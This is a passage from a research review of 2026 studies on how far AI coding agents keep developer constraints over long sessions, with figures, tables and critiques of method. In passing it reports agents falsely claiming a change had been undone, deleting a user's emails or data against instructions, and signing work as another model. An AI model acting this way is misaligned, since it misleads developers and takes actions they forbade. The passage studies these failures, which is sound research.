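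*Harness-IF* is the only one of these benchmarks that measures a baseline, which it does by running tasks on nine models with the target rule withheld. It labelled a rule's relation to the default when at least five models agreed. This method labelled 287 of the 642 rules, and most of the other labels came from earlier manual or model-assisted work. Huang and colleagues tested twelve models on 60 multi-turn tasks, and overall accuracy ranged from 72.1% for Step 3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Every model scored lower on rules that oppose the default than it did overall, by 5.8 points on average. Those rules make up just over half of the verdicts in the overall score, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is about 12 points.

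The weak model judge is unlikely to explain the gap, because the gap was larger (13.1 points) among verdicts from deterministic programs, although those cover a different mix of rules. Rules that oppose a default may also be harder for other reasons, such as requiring an extra step. The verdicts record only whether the agent passed, so they can't be used to calculate a reversion share. Small differences between models mean little here, because a model's score on the same task varied by an average of 15.6 points over three rounds, which is more than the difference between the first-place and last-place models.

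*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026), from the company Tessl, covers more recent models. It scores how closely agents follow skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for a type of task. Opus 4.8 has the highest score, 88.0. It is unclear whether the test is multi-turn, and its scores are hard to compare with those from the other benchmarks. For example, GLM-5.1 beats Kimi K2.6 by about 3 points on both *MTAC-IFBench* and *Harness-IF*, but by at least 25 on Tessl's benchmark.

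## How often do agents break explicit constraints in real projects?

In logs of real work, developers objected to a broken constraint about three times in every ten sessions. That estimate comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, which examined 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes where a developer corrected an agent or pushed back. The researchers labelled 38.33% of these episodes, or about 6,200, as violations of an explicit constraint. This was the most common of the seven types of problem, ahead of misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). An episode can have more than one label.

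The sessions took place between September 2024 and April 2026 in 1,639 public projects whose developers had chosen to save their logs. About 12,200 sessions used agents in a code editor, such as Cursor, and the other 8,300 used agents in a terminal, mostly Claude Code.

GPT-5.4 did most of the reading. It read each session whole, because a developer's objection in the eighth message may refer to an instruction in the third. It had to support every episode with quotations. After a second pass removed the weakly supported episodes, the model labelled the rest by type of problem, cause, damage and resolution. Two researchers had developed the categories for problems and causes over three rounds of reading samples. They then labelled 100 episodes by hand and resolved their disagreements. The model's labels matched theirs 84% of the time for the type of problem and 72% for the cause.

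The paper's definition of an explicit constraint requires an instruction that the developer stated literally, but the example published for this category fits less clearly. A developer wanted passwordless login, and the agent changed the project's cloud configuration in a way that replaced the database of user accounts and destroyed the existing data. After the developer objected furiously, the agent proposed changes that would have deleted the accounts again. The paper describes this as a constraint that the agent "should have inferred". The first change broke no explicit instruction, though the second attempt arguably did.

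Constraint violations made up a larger share of episodes in terminal sessions (49.49%) than in editor sessions (32.26%), but they were less frequent per message. Terminal sessions had 5.1 episodes of any kind per 100 developer messages and editor sessions had 13.2, which works out to roughly 2.5 violations per 100 messages in terminals and 4.3 in editors. The per-message comparison is not quite fair, since a terminal agent usually does more work per message.

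Across all types of problem, 90.5% of episodes led only to extra effort or lost trust for the developer, and 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. But agents rarely corrected their own mistakes without being told to, doing so in 3% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution.

### How many of the violations are reversions?

The researchers attributed 2.44% of all episodes to an overriding default. These episodes include about 300 constraint violations, or 4.91% of all violations. They attributed another 4.30% of all episodes to lost context, such as an agent returning to an earlier visual style after the developer had changed it.

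The low figure for defaults doesn't show that reversions are rare, because some may have been labelled as unexplained failures to follow a clear instruction. This residual category covers 36.49% of episodes and 73.68% of violations. An agent that writes `import requests` after an instruction to use httpx would fit it unless the labelling model identified requests as the default. If 5% of the category consisted of unrecognised reversions, the share of episodes caused by defaults would rise from 2.4% to about 4.3%. If all of it did, reversions would make up nearly 80% of constraint violations. The logs don't narrow this range much, because they provide no baseline.

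The accuracy of the labels for defaults is also almost unknown, because the 72% score covers all seven causes together and a sample of 100 episodes would contain only two or three caused by defaults. If the model wrongly assigned just 1% of the other episodes to defaults, about 40% of the episodes with that label would be mislabelled. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 label the same episodes, the two models agreed on the cause 60% of the time, slightly less than the two human labellers did.

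The published examples also suggest that the category mixes reversions to defaults with other failures. In one, an agent added checks for unusual cases to a script that the developer had asked to keep minimal, which is plausibly a reversion. In another, an agent refused to use an available language model because the agent's knowledge was out of date. In a third, an agent joined two commands with `&&`, which the developer's version of PowerShell did not accept. The developer had asked for a deployment without specifying command syntax, so the agent broke no explicit constraint.

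The "lost context" label has a similar weakness. It covers any output that contradicts something established earlier in the conversation, whether the agent lost the earlier text to compaction or still had it in context. As the httpx case showed, those two problems need different remedies.

### Fewer problems, but a larger share of violations

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell at a yearly rate of about ten per 100 messages. Constraint violations and inaccurate reports of the agent's own work grew as a share of all episodes, while the shares of faulty code and wrong diagnoses fell. The researchers suggest that training rewards working code more readily than following a particular developer's rules.

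The overall decline is probably partly real, but some of it may reflect a change in the mix of tools. Terminal sessions are concentrated in the later months and have about eight fewer episodes per 100 messages than editor sessions. A complete switch from editors to terminals would have produced most of a ten-point fall even if no agent had improved. The evidence for a growing share of violations is stronger, because the increase appears separately in both kinds of session.

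The share of episodes that are violations can grow even as violations become less frequent. Suppose that episodes fell from 20 to 10 per 100 messages while the share that were violations rose from 30% to 45%. Violations would have fallen from 6 to 4.5 per 100 messages, but a developer correcting an agent would be more likely to be dealing with a broken constraint.

Other data show much more friction between developers and agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions. An early release of this dataset supplied about a quarter of the sessions in the study above. In the Claude Code sessions up to September 2026, developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. These rates stayed fairly stable from January to September.

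Pushback, at 46 per 100 messages, is about nine times the rate of episodes in terminal sessions. Most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. Baumann and colleagues include reports that the code doesn't work and messages in which developers change their minds, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". A developer who objects to the same mistake four times also produces four instances of pushback, but usually only one episode. The model's classification of messages as pushback or not matched people's in 79% of a sample of 100. If the errors were equally common in both directions, they would change a figure near one half only slightly.

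So the pushback rate is a reasonable measure of how much steering agents need, but not of how often they break constraints. It may also be too low, because the logging tool saves a session when the developer commits code, so sessions that developers abandoned in frustration may be missing from the data.

### Checking commits against the instruction file

Complaints reveal only the problems that developers notice and report. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) instead compares finished code with the project's own instruction file. The researchers collected 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) made by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 projects, and matched each one to the version of the instruction file in force at the time.

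A small language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from these files. The researchers kept the 6,552 that were explicit, told the agent to do something specific, and left a trace in the files. "Run the linter" does not qualify because the finished code looks the same whether or not the agent ran it.

A second model then wrote ten candidate scripts for each instruction and ten pairs of invented commits, each pair containing one commit that followed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it gave the right answers on at least two pairs and another script largely agreed with it. This produced scripts for 4,123 instructions. For about half of those, no commit touched a relevant type of file, which left 2,053 instructions to evaluate, or 14% of the original candidates.

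On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits where it applied. But they always followed 54.4% of instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the other 8.3% only some of the time.

Small samples explain some of this split, but not all of it. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and 540 instructions had only one, so their result had to be 0% or 100%. But if every instruction had a 60% chance of being followed in each commit, only 28% of instructions with three commits would be always or never followed (0.6³ + 0.4³). Among instructions with at least three commits, the actual share was 87.3%, and it was barely lower among those with at least five.

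The table shows the categories with at least 40 evaluated instructions.

| Category | Instructions evaluated | Mean compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

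Only the difference between implementation details and testing remained statistically significant when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. Development process, which includes commit messages and branches, had the lowest compliance in the table, but only 14 of its 50 instructions had three or more relevant commits.

Copilot followed its instructions more often (66.0%) than Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%), and the gap between Copilot and Claude Code remained in the stricter tests. These rates don't fairly rank the agents, because the agents worked in different projects and received different kinds of instructions. The instruction files come from a dataset published in 2025, so many of the commits probably predate current models.

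### What faulty scripts do to the result

The scripts are the weakest part of this study. One of the researchers read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly tested the instruction they were written for. The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. In a hypothetical case, a file tells agents to name each test after the module it covers, "for example `test_parser.py`", and the script then requires a file called `test_parser.py` in every commit.

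A script like that fails every time, so its instruction falls into the group that agents "never" follow. Other scripts are too lenient: 62.3% of the accepted scripts report compliance when a commit contains nothing relevant to check. The researchers tried to exclude irrelevant commits, but only by file type, so a rule about naming tests could count as followed whenever an agent edited any Python file. Each fault repeats the same result across commits, which makes the split between "always" and "never" look sharper than it is.

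If 28.7% of the 2,053 scripts are faulty, as in the sample, average compliance among the correct scripts would be about 84% if every faulty script wrongly reported failure (59.8 ÷ 71.3), and about 44% if every faulty script wrongly reported success ((59.8 − 28.7) ÷ 71.3). The true figure is probably between these two, because the sample has faults in both directions, but the reported 59.8% may still be off by more than a few points.

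The scripts also examine whole files, not just the lines the agent changed. If a person broke a naming rule two years ago, every agent that edits that file may fail the check. Old violations that nobody fixed could therefore make it look as if agents never follow an instruction.

This design also misses constraints typed into the chat, because it covers only instructions in files, and it can't detect when a developer used the chat to permit an exception. It would catch the second library in the httpx case only if the developer had put the rule in an instruction file.

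### Rules that agents satisfy without reading them

Voria and colleagues did not measure a no-instruction baseline, so the split between "always" and "never" is hard to interpret. An agent that ignored the instruction file completely could produce a similar split. It would satisfy the rules that matched its defaults, and many others by copying the existing code, since instruction files often describe conventions that the project already follows. It would break the rest.

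The researchers think this is less of a problem for project-specific instructions than for generic good practice. That seems right for an unusual naming scheme but less so for a rule such as "add tests for new features".

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* shows that agents can satisfy a rule they have not read. The researchers gave four agents 106 real issues from 49 open-source projects that have rules on AI contributions. With no help, the agents almost never opened the file containing the rules. GPT-5.5 in Codex still ran the project's required checks in 92% of the relevant runs, apparently because it runs checks by default. GPT-5.3-Codex, in the same harness, did so in 4%. In most cases neither model had seen the rule, so the results alone don't show that GPT-5.5 was obeying it or that GPT-5.3-Codex was defying it.

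Agents followed the other rules less often. In 17–40% of runs, depending on the agent, they disclosed that an AI had written the code, though GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes falsely signed their work as Claude. No agent declined to contribute to a project that bans AI contributions, and none left a step to a human where the project required it, although there were only nine or ten usable runs per agent for that last rule. In 242 of the 248 violations in these unaided runs, the agent never opened the policy, so the violations are weak evidence about whether agents follow rules they know.

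The researchers also ran the agents with the relevant rule copied word for word into AGENTS.md. Disclosure rose to 60–77% for three of the four agents. The rate of running the required checks hardly changed, and GPT-5.3-Codex still ran them in only 2 of 26 runs. When the researchers named the broken rule in a message after the agent finished, GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in all 27 runs where it had skipped them. It was clearly able to follow the rule, but having the rule in its context was not enough to make it do so.

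Bans on AI contributions were different, and agents rarely obeyed them. When AGENTS.md quoted the ban, GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs and the other agents never refused. After a message telling them to withdraw their work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in none. These results don't transfer easily to constraints set by the user, because the ban came from the project's maintainers and obeying it meant refusing the user's request to fix the issue.

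### Why a rule that agents never follow is not drift

If an agent breaks a rule in every file from the first onward, its compliance rate is zero throughout and cannot fall. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex usually skipped the required checks, even in short, simple tasks with the rule loaded from the start.

The same applies to the 37.3% of instructions that agents never followed in the commits Voria and colleagues examined. Where compliance really was zero, drift can't be the cause. Drift is a more plausible explanation for lapses in the instructions that agents sometimes followed, but the data don't show when in a session the agent wrote each piece of code. A commit also records only the end result, so it misses any lapse that the agent or the developer fixed first. The study can't rule out drift, and McMillan found that compliance tends to fall as an agent writes more code in a session. But the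 study suggests that many of the violations in finished code have some other cause.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* also found that problems tended to recur across the sessions it logged. A session had a 52% chance of containing a problem if the previous session had one, compared with 34% if it didn't. Drift that built up in the previous session shouldn't carry over, because a new session starts with a fresh context. A missing or badly worded instruction could carry over, and might explain the pattern. But the same pattern could also appear if some developers complain more than others, even if the agent behaves the same way for all of them.

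These logs are also poorly suited to measuring drift directly. To save space, the researchers cut long agent turns to as few as 500 characters in very long sessions, compared with 5,000 in short ones. The model that searched for episodes therefore received the least detail about the agent's actions in the sessions where drift would matter most. Removing the limit in a test of 30 sessions produced a mostly similar set of episodes, with 81.8% overlap.

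### Reports of serious incidents

Severe violations are too rare to study well in ordinary logs, but developers often report them publicly. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* searched 16,586 reports filed on the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding tools and models, and confirmed 547 safety failures. The most common of the 33 types of failure was violating a constraint or instruction, with 221 incidents (40%). In 89 incidents, an agent lost track of the state of the project or of rules set earlier in the session. An incident could belong to several types, so these counts may overlap.

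In one report from September 2025, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service and wrote, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent edited an existing configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had undone the change and a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there. The agent had also added a library without checking that it would work on the service's platform, which caused a separate crash and an emergency rollback.

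The first failure was a lapse, since the rule was explicit and came with the request, but one report isn't enough to tell whether it was also a reversion or a result of drift.

The 40% figure is close to the 38% in the session logs, probably by coincidence. The researchers rated 60% of the reported incidents as high or critical severity, whereas about 9% of the episodes in the logs caused any system damage. People file public reports when an agent takes down their service, but rarely when it imports the wrong library. Like complaints in session logs, these reports can't show how often agents comply.

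## Do agents follow a constraint less as a session goes on?

Agents probably do follow a constraint less as a session goes on, on average, but the decline is very uneven, and the best measurement of it covers only one, rather artificial rule. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most with an instruction file requiring the agent to begin the body of every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function in a session.

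The instruction file gave an internal code audit as the reason for the comment, and a program checked the syntax tree for it. In the 200 sessions without an instruction file, the agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so all the compliance in the other sessions comes from the instruction. Because the agents leave the comment out by default, every lapse counts as a reversion. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an agent that lost track of the rule from one that returned to a habit.

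Each session consisted of a single user request. In most sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on one of five tasks in a Next.js website template. Two of the tasks needed about one function each, and the other three needed 15 to 18. Across the 1,150 sessions in this main group that had the rule, 63% of functions complied with it.

### What a 5.6% decline in the odds means

An odds ratio of 0.944 per function means that each additional function lowers the odds of compliance by 5.6%, which is different from lowering the compliance rate by 5.6 percentage points. Suppose an agent starts at 85% compliance, or odds of 5.67 to 1 (85 ÷ 15). If the effect were constant, the odds after ten more functions would be 5.67 × 0.944¹⁰ = 3.18, or 76% compliance. After twenty, they would be 1.79, or 64%. Using the 95% confidence interval for the ratio (0.937 to 0.951), compliance after twenty functions would be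 between 61% and 67%.

The effect varies. The table shows the three longer tasks. The last column gives compliance for functions 1–3, 4–15 and 16–23 of the session, counting only component files, which hold the reusable parts of a page.

| Task | Compliance, all functions | Odds ratio per function | Component files: early, middle, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login system | 72.7% | 1.005 | 90%, 55%, 84% |
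| Restructure a sidebar | 45.1% | 0.955 | 66%, 35%, 24% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 71.3% | 0.831 | 98%, 66%, 14% |

Compliance in the login task showed no overall trend, although in component files it dipped mid-session and then recovered. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files fell from almost perfect to almost none. Using the middle of each range, the odds of compliance fell by roughly 28% with each function, five times the headline figure. Files that define whole pages or layouts stayed highly compliant throughout. Agents wrote more of these towards the end of a session, so the overall compliance rate recovered slightly there, even though component files in two of the three tasks were least compliant at that stage.

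Agents omitted the comment from at least one function in 756 of the 1,150 sessions, and the median first omission in those sessions was at the fourth function. At most 82 of the 756 sessions were on the two short tasks, so agents omitted the comment at least once in at least 674 of the 690 longer sessions, where they wrote 15 or more functions. After the first omission, they still followed the rule in 55% of functions.

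An early median fits poorly with a gradual decline. McMillan points out that the average may combine sessions in which the agent never properly adopted the rule with sessions in which it followed the rule and later broke it. Only the second kind would be drift, and the pooled slope doesn't separate the two.

McMillan also didn't set out to measure this decline, which turned up during analysis of an experiment on how to lay out an instruction file. A slope this large would almost never arise by chance in a sample of this size. The bigger problem is that the experiment wasn't designed to isolate the effect of a function's position, so the functions an agent writes late in a session may differ from the early ones in other ways that affect whether it follows the constraint.

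The slope had the same direction in two smaller groups. The odds ratio was 0.971 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same template and 0.934 for Sonnet 4.6 on Umami, a larger web analytics project. The upper end of the interval for Opus is 0.999, so that result is barely distinguishable from no decline.

### The layout of the instruction file

None of the four features that McMillan deliberately varied had a detectable effect on compliance.

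| Feature | Versions tested | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | lines 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md only; with AGENTS.md; with two more in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

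These null results vary in strength. For length and contradiction, McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. The factor for length is about 0.10, so the data fit no trend about ten times better than a trend. For the contradicting rule it is 0.05, so the data fit no effect about twenty times better than an effect. This is decent evidence against a large effect within the range tested, but a 5,000-line file could still reduce compliance. The contradicting rule was also general. It told the agent not to put non-documentation comments inside function bodies and didn't mention `// @tracked`, so a rule that named the marker might reduce compliance more.

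There is no such support for the rule's position or the number of files. The largest observed differences were about 6 percentage points (67.7% against 61.8% and 61.7%), and the margin of error is also 6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a loss of about 12 points. McMillan's claim that the design rules out effects above about 6 points therefore seems too strong. Putting a rule at the top of a single file may help a little, but this experiment isn't precise enough to show whether it does.

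All four comparisons concern average compliance over a session. They leave open whether a shorter file or a better position would slow the decline.

The model and project made a clearer difference. With identical instruction files, Sonnet 4.6 complied in 67.7% of functions and Opus 4.6, the more capable model, in 54.9%. On the Umami project, Sonnet's rate was 56.7%. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0% when it wrote code, but in 38 of its 150 sessions it asked a clarifying question and wrote none. It also required a newer version of Claude Code that changed how the model reasons before answering. The higher rate could come from the model, the new Claude Code version or the exclusion of sessions without code, so it isn't good evidence that newer models have fixed the problem.

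### A registered test of fading rules

A finding that emerged during analysis needs a test planned in advance. Dhuri's *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* included one, with the hypothesis and analysis code published before any agent ran, but it settles very little.

Dhuri built twenty small web services and gave agents three consecutive tasks in each. The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. They ran in October 2026 on newer models than McMillan used, including Opus 5.5. One group had a 278-word rules file, with rules such as storing money as exact decimals and times in UTC. If agents followed the rules less over time, they should have introduced more defects per 100 lines in the third task than in the first.

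Automatic checkers raised 2.18 more flags per 100 added lines in the third task. The registered confidence interval, −0.08 to 4.96, includes zero, so the result was inconclusive. The rate didn't change in 43 of the 51 task sequences.

The larger problem was that the flags were wrong. Dhuri read all 31 in the finished code, without knowing which group each came from, and every one was a false alarm. One checker, for example, flagged comparisons of whole numbers of cents, which are safe. The fading test used the raw flags, so even a clear increase would probably not have meant that agents were breaking more rules.

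It is also doubtful that this experiment tested drift within a session. Codex saved a separate session file for each task, which suggests that it started each one with a fresh context. If so, the experiment instead tested whether an agent follows rules less closely as a project grows.

The plan was to run a follow-up, with the rules repeated at every step, for any agent whose flags rose by more than one per 100 lines. Claude Code's rose by 3.04 and Codex's by 4.55. But Dhuri didn't calculate the statistics until November 11, more than two weeks after the runs had ended, and the follow-up never took place.

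The most visible pattern across the three tasks was that Codex's early reading of a rule persisted. Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it. The file called for idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, on any operation that a client might retry. Codex added them to operations that weren't mentioned in the task, and the tests failed because they never sent such a key. In the four worst projects, Codex did this in the first task, and the requirement stayed in the code for the next two. Each project was run only once, but the result shows how an early reading can last even if each task starts afresh.

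The study also tested forbidden actions, such as calling a destructive administrative command. Each of those tests had only one task, so they can't show whether agents follow a constraint less as a session goes on. In 5 of the 90 runs with a filter, agents attempted a forbidden request, and the filter blocked every attempt.

### Steps, context length or type of file?

With each function in McMillan's sessions, the agent has taken more steps, the context contains more text, and the mix of files is different. Any of these could produce the slope.

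The type of file matters, because late functions in page and layout files still had the comment while late functions in component files mostly didn't. If the agent had simply lost the rule after a certain number of steps or tokens, late functions in both groups would have lacked the comment. But compliance also fell within component files, so the type of file can't be the whole explanation. The kind of function may also matter, since an agent might write the main components first and add short helper functions later, and it might not think a one-line helper needs an audit comment. McMillan found that the size and kind of function did shift with position, but couldn't tell whether this caused the decline.

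Varying the number of steps and the context length independently would separate their effects. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) came close to this, though the models were investigating a server fault, not writing code. At the second turn, twelve models read a file with eight formatting rules. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long incident report. In some runs, the models also received descriptions of 20 extra tools, which added about 10,000 tokens.

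Mistral Large 3 is the clearest example. Without the extra tools, it followed the rule against bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, though it included a required incident number every time. With the extra tools, compliance with the bullet-point rule was already down to 50% at turn 5, but it ended at the same 20%. The longer context therefore seems to have reduced compliance early in the session, as further conversation did later.

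The other models varied a lot. Between turns 5 and 25, without the extra tools, the share of reports that broke at least one rule rose for seven models and stayed level or fell for the other five. Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in these runs. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one in every run, even at turn 5, so its non-compliance was constant rather than drift.

Across about 4,000 responses, the number of tokens predicted failure, but the number of turns did not. This suggests that context length matters more than elapsed steps, though the content of the added text seems to matter at least as much as its length. For two models, Gamage replaced the cloud-management tools with neutral ones whose descriptions were at least as long. The neutral tools produced 38% of the original effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B, whereas they should have done as much harm as the original tools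 if length alone were responsible.

The title's claim that prohibitions decay and requirements persist also goes further than the data. Most of the decay was in the ban on bullet points, with less in the ban on code blocks. Rules against the word "however" and against the first person held up well in the four models with detailed records. Qwen 3.5 failed a requirement to end each response with a fixed tag more than half the time at every length. Copying may also explain some of the decay in the bullet-point ban, since a model that has used bullet points once can see them in its own earlier messages.

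### Evidence from longer conversations

Experiments outside coding have produced mixed results on the effect of conversation length. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models in 1,400 open-ended conversations of 50 turns each, and adherence fell substantially as turns and constraints accumulated. When the researchers reset the constraints partway through, the models recovered their initial performance but then declined faster than before. This suggests that models can still follow a newly given rule in a long conversation, but that length still weakens adherence somewhat.

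By contrast, *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), which studies models as they revise proposals, reports that context length does not explain drift. Models produced more complex proposals when the researchers pressed them for improvements than when the prompts were neutral, whatever the length of the output. However, the final contexts averaged between about 4,000 and 20,000 tokens, which is short for a coding session. At that scale, the user's requests along the way can evidently matter more than context length.

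A change can also appear early and then stay level. *ContextEcho* (2026) asked models unrelated questions at various points in long coding sessions, such as which programming language they liked best. Some answered quite differently than in a fresh conversation, where they were cautious. This shift was sometimes present at the earliest point measured and persisted without growing. The finding concerns a model's manner, not its compliance with rules, but it suggests that a study of drift that compares only the middle of a session with the end could find no change even if the agent was behaving differently from how it would in a new session.

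The turn-by-turn decline that Wen and colleagues measured in Claude Code also appeared in a second harness, OpenCode. Their benchmark can't isolate the effect of session length, because the rules and the mix of projects also changed as the turns went on.

### When the rule disappears from the context

Long sessions also get compacted, and experiments on compaction give clearer results. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an email inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions as its context grew to 100,000 tokens. The harness then compacted each session into a summary, and a scripted user message told the agent to carry on. The agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary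 had left out the instruction.

This agent followed the rule through 100,000 tokens and often broke it once the rule's text was gone. The comparison is imperfect because the message to carry on came only after compaction and may have encouraged the agent to act. But the instruction was missing in 28 of 30 cases, so losing the rule is most likely the main cause.

Length still matters indirectly, because longer sessions are harder to summarise. When Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into sessions of different lengths, the best summaries of 10,000-token tool-use sessions kept about 90% of them. The share fell as sessions grew towards 100,000 tokens, while the summaries stayed about the same size. They also tested 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, each paired with the coding session that resolved the issue. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of these. Most of the summarising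 models were fairly small, so the leading agents may lose fewer constraints.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a command-line program without copying the original, accessing the internet or wrapping the original in new code. On average, about one of these three rules was missing from the summary after the first compaction, and about two were missing after the tenth. An agent may still follow a rule that is missing from the summary, so an omission isn't necessarily a violation.

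This loss barely showed in task scores. Salle and colleagues found no measurable difference in scores between compacting at 160,000 tokens and at 380,000 for the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to judge. Agents can recover the state of their work by reading their own files, but a rule the user typed into the chat may exist nowhere else. In real sessions from the SWE-chat collection, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The httpx instruction is the kind that summaries tend to drop.

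Losing a rule this way should produce a sudden fall in compliance at compaction, not a steady decline. Averaging over sessions with compactions at different points could easily make these sudden falls look like a steady decline. The decline McMillan reports probably has another source, because those sessions were mostly short (a median of 14 agent turns) and many first omissions came within a few functions.

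### The experiment that nobody has run

None of this work closely matches the httpx case. A matching experiment would forbid a measured default, such as a library the model nearly always chooses, and vary the session length while keeping the rule and the type of task the same. No published experiment from 2026 appears to do both.

Several studies each cover part of this question. Huang and colleagues measured defaults, but they compared kinds of rule rather than early and late parts of a session. Zhu and colleagues found near-unanimous defaults, which would be ideal for testing whether compliance declines, but each run was a fresh session. Gamage varied session length but assumed that bullet points were a default, without measuring how often each model used them when no rule forbade it.

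McMillan's experiment comes closest to testing this, since it has a measured baseline and tracks one rule through each session. But that rule only requires an extra line, `// @tracked`, whereas a rule to use httpx requires the agent to replace one working library with another. The agent also has to remember the comment for every function, while it chooses a library about once per file.

It is hard to say which rule agents would stop following sooner. Existing httpx code should help them keep using httpx, because agents tend to copy what is already in a project. But in the dashboard task, compliance fell to 14% in later component functions even though nearly all of the early ones had the comment. A familiar alternative such as requests might make compliance fall even faster, or the choice of library might be noticeable enough that the agent checks the rule each time.

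## Do agents drop constraints when there are many of them?

A developer who asks for httpx usually has other rules too. An agent is less likely to follow all the rules when there are more of them, but much of that drop would happen even if it followed each rule as reliably as before, because each added rule is another chance to fail. The best-known study of the subject, which introduced the term "constraint decay", mostly measured a different problem, in which agents generally followed the rules but wrote code that didn't work.

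### The constraint decay study

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, had agents repeatedly build the same web service from an empty folder under different rules. The service was the back end of a site for publishing articles, with 19 operations such as registering a user or posting a comment. Every version had to use a specified web framework, the library that handles incoming requests. The study used eight frameworks, four for Python and four for JavaScript.

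The researchers then added up to three requirements:

- Divide the code into four layers, each in its own directory, with a strict rule about which layer may import from which.
- Store the data in a named database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite.
- Reach the database through a named data-access library (SQLAlchemy for Python, Sequelize for JavaScript).

Level 0 had none of these requirements, and level 3 had all of them. The possible combinations made 80 tasks. The same 291 assertions checked how the running service responded in every version.

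The seven models included GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, most of them now at least a generation old. Each ran in one or both of two harnesses. Mini-SWE-Agent gives the model only a command line, and OpenHands adds tools for editing and searching. To save money, the researchers ran three of the models on only 16 of the tasks.

Eight combinations of model and harness passed more than half of the assertions at level 0. By level 3, their pass rates had fallen by an average of 30 percentage points, with individual drops between 13.6 and 45.5. Dente and colleagues measured the effect of each requirement by comparing pairs of tasks that differed only in that requirement.

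| Added requirement | Average change in assertions passed |
|---|---|
| Four-layer architecture | −9.1 points |
| PostgreSQL | −19.3 points |
| SQLite | −14.3 points |
| SQLAlchemy | −1.5 points |
| Sequelize | −0.6 points |

The last two effects are smaller than their standard errors, so they could easily be zero. If the number of rules alone were the problem, requiring a data-access library should have lowered scores about as much as requiring a database. For GPT-5.2, the score rose from 27.1% at level 2 to 48.0% at level 3, though each figure comes from only twelve runs. The researchers think the extra rule helped this model by making the intended approach clearer.

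Requiring a database probably hurts agents' performance so much because it adds work. Level 0 didn't require one, so an agent could have passed the tests by keeping all data in memory while the server ran.

### Following the rules but failing the tests

Nearly all of the 30-point fall came from code that failed the tests. Dente and colleagues also set a run's score to zero if it broke any of the added requirements, but when they recalculated the scores without this penalty, no score changed by more than 2.7 points. For the eight capable combinations, the average fall shrank only from 29.6 points to 28.4.

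The researchers also had GPT-5.2 classify the failed runs of two models in Mini-SWE-Agent. It attributed two of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 194 failures (1.0%) to a broken constraint, and none of MiniMax-M2.5's 28. About 71% of each model's failures were logic errors, in which the server started but responded wrongly. Almost half of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors involved the database, such as queries that returned the wrong records. Half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors occurred because the Fastify framework rejects a certain kind of request if it has no content.

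These figures probably understate violations somewhat. Each failed run got only one label, so a run with both a logic error and a broken rule might count only as a logic error. Removing the penalty can't change the score of a run that passed no tests. The compliance checks also read the code without running it. The check for SQLAlchemy looks for little more than an import, so an agent could import the library, write its database queries by hand and still pass. Even so, broken rules are very unlikely to explain most of a 30-point fall.

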